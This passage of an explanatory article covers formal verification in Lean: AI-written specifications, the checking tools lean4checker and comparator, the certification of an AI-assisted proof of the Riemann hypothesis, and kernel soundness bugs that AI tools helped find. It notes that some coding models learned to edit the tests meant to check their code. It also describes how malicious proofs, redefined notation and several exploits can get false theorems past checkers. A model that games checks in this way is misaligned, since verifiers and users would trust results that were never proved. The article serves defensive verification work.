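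Neither check helps when the original specification is wrong. One design described a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers, and the agent had to prove that two computers are never leaders in the same term. The agent first claimed that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second AI reviewing the work pointed out that the first step was impossible. The agent then proved the property. The proof showed that, because of a mistake in the design, no computer in a group of two or more could ever become a candidate, so there could never be two leaders. The proof was valid, but it did not show that a working version of the protocol would have the same property.

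Strelbytska and colleagues also filtered out translated tasks that Verus accepted without a proof. They removed 145 of the 6,070 tasks translated by a conventional program and 1,235 of the 13,608 translated by an AI. Some of these properties may have been true but easy to prove, so the counts do not show how many designs had mistakes.

### AI systems that write their own specifications

*Provably Safe AI* explains that the physicist Max Tegmark uses the term *vericoding* for when a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Most benchmarks for verified code divide the work this way. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the Vericoding Benchmark, in which the model receives a specification and fills in the missing code and proofs.

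The best models have become very good at proving that programs meet their specifications. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark in Lean. Without special tools, the agents solved between 93 and 100 of them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 tasks in a test set from TLA-Verus, with three attempts per task. The TLA-Verus tasks concern designs, so the proofs do not show that any running software follows those designs.

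In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, the model must also write the specification. It must prove this specification equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove it correct. Success rates were very low, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a failure could come from the specification, the program or the proof. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER and VERINA, the strongest agents found errors in the benchmarks' specifications and in several cases proposed corrections.

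A specification is hard to grade even with a correct reference specification. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications in four setups, and Lean accepted 85% to 96% of those for the VERINA tasks as well-formed. A well-formed specification can still be wrong, such as the empty-list specification for sorting. A stronger test is to try to prove that the new specification is equivalent to the reference, but the two may be equivalent even if no proof is found.

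*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's own specification covers what the user asked for. It uses 400 tasks in four programming languages, each with a list of conditions that the specification should include. A solver checks whether the model's postcondition implies each condition on the list. For preconditions it checks the reverse, so that a model gets no credit for excluding inputs that the program should handle. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the four models, without any repair of failed programs.

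| Language | Verified against the model's own specification | Verified, and the specification covered the whole requirement | Verified against a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73% | 30% | 87% |
| Java | 90% | 65% | 96% |
| Rust | 96% | 68% | 98% |
| Python | 79% | 76% | 95% |

Across all four models, 71% of programs passed the verifier, but only about 44% also had a specification that covered the whole requirement. So more than a third of the programs that passed had an incomplete specification. The grading software may have wrongly marked some of these specifications as incomplete, because it gives no credit for parts it cannot interpret.

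Repairing a program does little to make its specification complete. When DeepSeek V3.2 could revise its C programs in response to the verifier's messages, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Asking for more careful specifications improved coverage but could make the proofs harder. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked for them in Rust, it covered more of the requirements, but the share of its programs that passed fell from 91% to 60%, so the weaker specifications would look better by pass rate alone.

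*SWE-Proof* found the same bottleneck in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 tasks without help. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it still resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When it was given a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. A specification also shows which functions need to change, but the model did about seven points worse when given only that information than when given the full specification.

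A panel of language models approved only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote on its own. The rejected specifications usually described some of the required behavior correctly but left out the rest. Language models also wrote the specifications that *SWE-Proof* supplied, but those models could see the correct patch and its tests. This suggests that working out what the issue requires is harder than expressing it in a formal language.

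A proof in *SWE-Proof* applies to a version of the changed functions written in the verifier's own language, not directly to the Python code that a project would use. It also relies on assumptions about the other functions that the changed functions call. To check that the translated code matches the Python, the developers compared the two versions of the correct fix on at least 100,000 inputs per task. They describe the result as evidence, not as a proof.

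### Verification in industry

Some companies verify the code they run. Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt includes code in Rust, which a tool called Aeneas translates into Lean. This lets the team prove theorems about the code as its engineers wrote it. The engineers keep optimizing the code for new hardware, so the team has to keep updating the proofs. In his April 2026 talk, also titled *Lean*, de Moura quoted Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

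A larger project, Signal Shot, began in April 2026. The messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers plan to verify both the Signal protocol, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people, and the Rust code that implements it. These are separate tasks because the protocol itself could be flawed, and the code could fail to implement it correctly.

De Moura expects AI to write the proofs and draft the specifications, but he thinks a person will still have to read each specification and confirm that it matches what they intended. Google's tool Anneal may make that easier, because developers write Lean specifications in comments beside their Rust code, so a reviewer can read the two together.

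## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean requires less trust than Dafny, because its kernel rechecks every proof the rest of the system produces. This matters most for proofs that people can't check themselves. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were only 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. From January 2003 to August 2014, Hales led a project to check the proof by computer. In November 2026, mathematicians took about a day to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read.

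### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean is also a programming language, and every expression in it has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a function that doubles a natural number has the type ℕ → ℕ. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term, or expression, of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

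A false statement is also a type, but nobody can construct a term of that type if Lean's logic is sound. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns against confusing a statement with its proof. Lean will accept a definition that gives the statement 2 + 2 = 5 a name, but that definition does not prove the statement.

Here is a short theorem with its proof. If p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

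```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The statement is p ∧ q → q ∧ p, and the proof comes after `:=`. A proof of p ∧ q is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The proof here is therefore a function that takes a pair, h, and returns its two proofs in the opposite order.

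The kernel checks it like this:

- h has the type p ∧ q, so `h.right` has the type q and `h.left` has the type p.
- `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof that both are true, so `And.intro h.right h.left` has the type q ∧ p.
- The whole function has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which matches the theorem.

If the author had forgotten to swap the two parts, the function would have the type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it.

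A proof about every natural number is also a function. For the theorem about the sum of the first n odd numbers, the function takes any n and returns a proof of the formula for that n. Induction builds this function from a proof for n = 0 and a proof of the step from n to n + 1, and the kernel has to check each proof only once.

The kernel can also calculate. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, whose proof term can be very short because the kernel does the arithmetic during the check. So the length of a term is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean stores it under its name, and later proofs can refer to it without repeating its proof.

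### Building the term

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They usually write tactics, which are instructions for building a term. *Lean (proof assistant)*, an encyclopedia article, proves the same theorem with tactics:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The line `intro h` assumes a proof h of p ∧ q, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. The next line splits that goal into q and p, and the last two lines prove them from h. The resulting term is the one the kernel checked above. A more powerful tactic, `grind`, can replace all four lines by searching for a proof.

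Lean's elaborator runs tactics and fills in missing details. It is large, and users can extend it with their own tactics and notation. Some of this code has bugs, but a bug that produces a wrong term does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the term. The same is true when an AI model writes the proof, because the kernel checks only the finished term.

However, the elaborator also translates the statement of the theorem, and the kernel can't check whether that translation matches what a reader sees on the screen. Lean lets users redefine almost any notation, including the symbol for the natural numbers. The Lean community's guide warns that someone could use this to write a theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. The kernel could then correctly accept a proof of the altered statement.

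### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other in a proof.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. For example, we can construct fractions from pairs of whole numbers, and this axiom makes the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) the same fraction.
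- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any type that has at least one, without a method for finding it. With the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

The theorem `and_swap` needs none of them, but much of ordinary mathematics depends on them.

Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. Adding 0 = 1 would make every statement provable, much as `assume(false)` does in Verus. Lean also has a placeholder for unwritten proofs, called `sorry`, and replaces each use of it with an axiom called `sorryAx`.

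Adding an axiom can be reasonable when a proof relies on an established result that would be very hard to formalize. In a Lean forum discussion, Rute (2025) accepted this use but argued that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

The kernel calculates slowly, so a tactic can run compiled code instead and use an axiom to make the kernel accept the result without checking it. The compiled code may use fast replacements that library authors supply for slow definitions, and an invalid proof can pass if a replacement behaves differently from the original. Recent versions of Lean record a separate axiom for each such calculation.

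### Four levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution even if the model does not intend to deceive, because some coding models learned in training to edit the tests meant to check their code.

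The developers describe four levels of checking. The simplest is to look for two blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This protects against unfinished proofs and faulty tactics. But the marks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is only `sorry`. Users therefore have to trust that the imported files state their theorems properly and use no unsound axioms.

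The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those used by the results it depends on. If `sorryAx` is on the list, some part of the proof is missing. If only Lean's three standard axioms appear, no part of the proof is missing and it uses no added axioms, provided that nobody has tampered with Lean's records. Someone can write a tactic that tampers with them by using a low-level function to add a theorem that the kernel has never checked.

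A program called lean4checker catches this trick. When Lean builds a project, it saves the finished proofs in files. lean4checker sends those proofs through the kernel again, including any that bypassed it the first time. This also catches some accidental errors, such as bugs in how Lean handles several proofs at once.

Lean4checker has two main weaknesses against a determined attacker. It assumes that the saved files have a valid format, so a deliberately corrupted file might make it accept an invalid proof. Building a project runs its tactics, which can do anything other programs on the computer can do, and if the tactics compromise the computer, no later check on it is reliable. Replaying the proofs also does not show whether someone has changed the meaning of the statement.

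The highest level of checking uses a program called comparator. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Someone else then submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data.
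2. It checks that the theorem in the solution is identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof to the kernel.

With an optional setting that the developers recommend for possibly malicious proofs, comparator also uses several other kernels, written independently of the official one.

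Comparing the statements exposes redefined notation and a simpler trick that Rute mentions, which is to place contradictory assumptions before the theorem so that anything follows from them. The original challenge doesn't contain those assumptions, so the two theorems differ. The sandbox and the export keep the solution's tactics away from the final check, because the kernels receive only data.

A user of comparator still has to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not build the solution beforehand, because malicious code in it could alter the challenge. The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware, and it has a known weakness that comparator's instructions explain how to work around. Lean's logic must also be sound, comparator must work correctly, and the kernels must not all share a bug that the proof exploits.

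Comparator is less reliable when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an answer, which the solver should define as "true" or "false". The solver could instead define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis", and comparator would accept the trivial proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Lean's developers therefore insist that another verifier, possibly a person, check every definition the solver supplies.

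Comparator became part of standard practice within months. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, originally built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. In December 2025, Rute described it as a beta version at best. By August 2026, Anthropic called it the standard validation tool in an announcement of a new result on the zeta function. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses it to verify every solution.

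### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the distribution of prime numbers can deviate from its average pattern.

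On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Understanding AI estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously" and expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Unnecessary code makes a formal proof harder to read and slower to check, but doesn't invalidate it.

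Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on his blog, the Xena Project, for anyone assessing a proof "checked in Lean". In Xataka's summary, the questions are whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions in a joint statement certifying the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces the joint statement in full. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own checks.

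### Whether the statement is correct

Alpöge did not write the formal statement himself. He used the one in Mathlib:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This definition states the hypothesis that a complex number s has real part 1/2 whenever the zeta function is zero at s, s is not one of the trivial zeros, and s is not 1. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where the ordinary function has none. The last condition keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

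Mathlib's version of the hypothesis existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this part of the library. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions, a classical result about primes. A serious mistake in the definitions might well have blocked that proof, so its success is some evidence that the definitions are right. Mathlib's maintainers and experts in number theory have also reviewed the statement of the hypothesis.

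A formal statement can have a familiar name but a different meaning. The Lean community's guide warns that someone could prove a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that is not the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib does not already state a theorem, the guide says a Lean expert should confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim.

### Whether the code compiles

Compiling the library runs its tactics, builds the proof terms and sends them to the kernel. This took hours, and Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* recalls a livestream of the progress bar. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. So did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.

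Dozens of other people also compiled the library, and their computers produced the same proof export. An isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. If only Alpöge had compiled the code, others would have had to trust his computer and his report. Because the exports matched, they could also be confident that they were all checking the same proof.

Such agreement requires the same versions of Lean and Mathlib, because both change often and code that works with one version can fail with another. Lean projects therefore include files that record the exact versions to use.

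A Lean file can compile even if it doesn't prove the theorem it states. Lean gives only a warning for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and it compiles code with added axioms normally. A library could assume the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, derive it in one line and still compile.

### Whether the code proves that statement

Sutherland checked which axioms the proof uses and found that all five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof therefore does not assume the hypothesis or leave part of the argument unproved.

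The Lean and Mathlib communities also had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was about Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. They wrote a small file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, because importing Alpöge's library could have changed the statement's notation or definitions. They then compared the file with the theorem using comparator and the comparison mode of a separate program, con-leche. Both comparisons showed an exact match.

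Sutherland used con-leche to check the statements of all five main theorems. They cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … He also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This can help reveal a faulty definition, because the equivalence might fail if Mathlib defined the zeta function incorrectly.

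The phrase "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can cause confusion here. The result applies to every Dirichlet L-function, but the proof does not settle similar conjectures about much broader families of functions.

### Whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean

A proof could meet the other three conditions and still be wrong if a bug in the kernel allowed an invalid step. To guard against this, the communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Agreement among kernels is therefore more convincing than agreement among LLM judges. Still, programmers working from the same description of Lean's logic could all copy an error from it.

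Sutherland ran nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, on the exported proof. It accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, using 80 parallel threads. Con-leche took about three minutes. These runs were much shorter than compilation, partly because the export contains finished proof terms, so the checkers don't have to run tactics. Rubinstein also ran nanoda, and it accepted 1,484,729 declarations (the definitions, theorems and other items in the export).

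Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, though five initially reached a limit on the number of calculation steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Like a timeout in Dafny, these initial failures were not evidence against the proof.

The joint statement names Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export by 21 November. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log from the next day listed two tasks as unfinished: his own recheck of the full export with that kernel and an end-to-end run. The statement probably refers to someone else's run. The official kernel had already accepted every module during compilation, and unwire.hk reports that a replay of the modules had also succeeded.

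All these checkers worked from a data file, so malicious code in the library could not affect them. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. These formal proofs help with concerns about Lean's logic as well as bugs in the software.

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That describes the risk of an invalid step well, but users must also trust Mathlib's definitions and the tools that compared the statements. These risks seem very small here. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of a hidden problem was approximately zero.

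Buzzard's questions also help readers judge objections. On the day of the release, a graduate student in physics claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and on 23 November she announced that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Singal reports that her claims spread widely among people skeptical of AI, but that experts still considered the proof sound. To refute a proof like this, a critic would have to find a wrong definition, an extra assumption, a mismatch between the statements or an error in the checkers.

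### After the checks

The checks established the result before anyone could fully explain it. Alpöge admitted in his note that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has since published a draft that explains some of the methods. The number theorist James Maynard told reporters that mathematicians still had to extract the essential ideas from the formal proof, according to TecnoAndroid.

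As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The institute offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, but considers awarding it only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The listing reflects those rules and is not evidence of a flaw in the proof.

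On the day Alpöge released his library, Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another proof, by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified Alpöge's 17 million lines.

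## Errors in the proof checkers themselves

Mathematicians used several kernels to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because any one of them might have had a bug. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed five bugs that could make the official kernel accept a proof of a false statement. People had found all five with the help of AI models.

### Why one contradiction is enough

A soundness bug is an error that makes a proof checker accept a proof of something that does not follow from its axioms. A bug that lets through a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose a checker has accepted proofs that 7 is prime and that 7 is not prime. The statement "7 is prime or there is a largest prime" follows from the first proof. Since the second proof rules out "7 is prime", it follows that there is a largest prime. The same argument works for any other statement, including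 a famous conjecture or its opposite.

In Lean, `False` is a statement with no proof. A proof of it would let someone prove any other statement by considering every case, because there are no cases to consider. People looking for soundness bugs therefore try to prove `False`.

When a bug lets a checker accept a proof of `False`, the other theorems it has accepted are in doubt only if their own proofs depend on the bug. Checking those proofs again with a corrected kernel settles the question.

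A false result can also get through without a kernel bug. An error in the compiled code that some tactics run can produce a contradiction. The tools around the kernel can also fail, for example by failing to detect that a solver has changed the theorem. In the *Lean Kernel Arena* discussion started by Breitner (2026), Rute mentions recently discovered tricks that worked against the comparison tool SafeVerify but not against comparator.

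### Searching for bugs with AI

In 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and some in alternative kernels for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none there was only weak evidence that the official kernel had no bugs, since people using other models found several in it in July and August.

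Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's list of kernel fixes, the kernel did not check for free variables in opaque definitions, whose contents the rest of a proof cannot see. In the proof of `and_swap`, the function introduces the variable h, which gives it a meaning. If a term mentions h but nothing introduces it, h is free, and the term depends on something that nobody has supplied.

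According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug, #14484. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, and the developers released a fix on 22 July.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in nearly a century.

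On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, although it contained no `sorry` and both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Lean's developers explain what happened in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

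The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because this definition uses lists of the type being defined, the kernel generates an extra type to check it.

Some types also have a parameter that their contents never use. For example, a program might store every length as a plain number but attach the parameter "meters" or "feet", so that nobody adds feet to meters by mistake. When the kernel generated its extra type, it dropped unused parameters without checking them, so someone could supply a meaningless term as the parameter and derive a contradiction from it.

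Lean's elaborator does check these parameters, so the trick would not have worked in ordinary source code. The disproof's code bypassed the elaborator and passed its definition directly to the kernel. Comparator did not help either because the faulty definition survives export, as Lean (2026) warned when it released the fix.

Nanoda had a different bug. It checked the unused parameters, but when a term extracted a field from a structure, it did not check the name of the structure's type. It therefore accepted the term that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was out of date.

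Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

### Three more bugs in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. All three need deliberately constructed input, according to the release notes for Lean 4.34 (2026). They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for people who check only their own code.

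One of them, #14807, involved the boundary between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which is safe only if users can't extract data from a proof. For example, one proof that some natural number is less than 2 might use 0, and another might use 1. If Lean let users extract the number, the two equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1.

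The kernel therefore blocks such extraction from proofs. To decide whether the block applies, it calculates a type, and a specially built term could make this calculation get stuck. The kernel should have rejected the term, but it treated the term as ordinary data and allowed the extraction. The developers later found a copy of the faulty check elsewhere in the kernel and fixed that too.

Another bug, #14806, came from how the kernel saved the results of its equality tests, which it runs constantly. The test never declares different terms equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. If the kernel had found that a equals b and b equals c, it also recorded that a equals c, even when a direct test would not have recognized them as equal. So the result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons.

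An attacker could choose the order of the comparisons to make the kernel generate an inconsistent induction rule, and the kernel did not recheck the rules it generated. Lean's August 2026 release fixed the shortcut and added the missing check. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

The last of the three, #14838, was in the Lean runtime, like the memory flaw that the search of lean-zip had uncovered. The runtime counts the references to each piece of data, and it used a 32-bit counter that can reach about 2.1 billion. It did not check whether the counter had exceeded this limit and wrapped around to a negative number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make Lean release memory that the kernel still needed, and eventually get a proof of `False` accepted. Kernels that do not use the Lean runtime,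 such as nanoda, were unaffected.

The same release required a newer version of GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers. Earlier versions of GMP have bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of the same theorem that fits in a screenshot and has Lean's blue check marks.

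Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick, which exploits a bug in a Lean function for extracting part of a string. If someone requests one byte from a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Nothing checked that the two matched. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while compiled evaluation could "prove" that it contained text. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

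The kernel worked correctly. The compiled evaluation came from the `native_decide` tactic, which adds an axiom that `#print axioms` lists. Comparator rejects the proof if the user permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The check marks would have misled only someone who checked nothing else.

Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch while experimenting with AI code review. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch within five days.

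### How much belongs in the kernel

The traditional defense against soundness bugs is a kernel small enough for people to review closely. Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of the system, but according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it still has to infer types, perform calculations, compare terms, check inductive types and generate their induction rules. Optional extensions handle numbers and strings.

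After the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, criticized this design in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. A reader on Hacker News quoted his claim that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". Proof objects are complete proofs stored as data, like Lean's proof terms.

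HOL Light, a proof assistant that Paulson uses as an example, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Code outside the kernel builds inductive types and recursive functions, and the kernel checks every step. A mistake in that code normally causes an error message instead of a false theorem. If Lean worked this way, the unchecked parameter behind the Collatz disproof would probably have been harmless.

Some readers defended the larger kernel. Lean and Rocq can evaluate recursive functions inside the kernel, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of such a calculation separately. Many users also want to write programs and proofs in the same system. One reader argued that some part of every proof assistant has to do this logical work, whether or not people call it the kernel.

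In 2016, on his blog Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer argued more broadly for calculation in the kernel. He said that 20th-century logicians studied what people can prove in principle, but computers raise the question of how to prove things in practice. He wanted checkers that are both trusted and flexible enough to let mathematicians express their work directly.

A small kernel also depends on other software being correct. HOL-style systems rely on the type system of their programming language to stop other code from creating false theorems, and a bug there could let false theorems through even if the kernel were correct. A runtime error like the overflowing counter could corrupt a 500-line kernel as easily as a large one.

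The July and August bugs still support Paulson's main point, because three of them were in the kernel's more elaborate features. But the proof objects he blames for large kernels also let Lean export a finished proof as data, so anyone can write another kernel and check the proof without running Lean.

### Comparing kernels in the Arena

Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test these other kernels. It runs each kernel on a collection of exported proofs, some valid and some invalid, and records which ones the kernel accepts. It had five checkers in February and now compares 36, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and assembly language, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Another 30 tests are corner cases with no agreed answer.

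The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, but some of the tests appear to be based on the July and August bugs, so a kernel with those bugs fixed should pass them. The results don't show how a kernel would handle an invalid proof that uses a method nobody has thought of yet.

Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. They make 29 of these errors, but on only 14 of the 97 proofs. Six of the nine checkers, written in five programming languages, accept the same invalid proof. Using a different language clearly did not stop programmers from making the same mistake, although some of the six are probably variants of one another and some tests are harder than others.

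An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, one of the nine. Its Arena page describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two of the invalid proofs.

Some errors of this kind cannot lead to a contradiction. In January, nanoda failed a test because it accepted the label "theorem" on a definition that was not a proof. Breitner explained that nobody could use this to prove `False`, but nanoda's developer added the check anyway.

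Kernels can also reject valid proofs, so when two kernels disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that lean4lean rejects all the invalid proofs but also seven valid ones, including a very large one named navier-stokes-euler.

### Proving that a kernel is sound

Tests can cover only a limited number of proofs, so some developers try to prove that the kernel itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* reports that parts of lean4lean have been verified and that this work has already exposed one soundness bug. The checkers con-leche and con-ron have a stronger guarantee that they never accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

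The condition about set theory is needed because the guarantee covers Lean's logic as well as the program. A kernel could follow every rule and still accept a contradiction if the rules were inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any such guarantee has to assume something from outside the system. For Lean, the usual assumption is standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

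The kernels can fail to accept a valid proof without violating the guarantee. Neither con-leche nor con-ron gave a wrong verdict in the Arena, but each declined to judge three invalid proofs and six valid ones. A kernel that declined every proof would also satisfy the guarantee, so a kernel's usefulness depends on how many real proofs it can handle. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib and handled the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

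A proof about a kernel's code does not rule out errors in the compiler or the hardware. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in the Lean runtime could affect it despite the proof. Con-ron is written in Rust and avoids that risk, but its users have to trust the Rust compiler.

A kernel has to check the proof that con-leche is sound. If only Lean's official kernel did this, a bug there could undermine the guarantee. Other kernels can check the proof too. An Arena test named con-leche, which appears to contain con-leche's own code, passes in nanoda and many other kernels.

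### Whether several kernels make errors negligible

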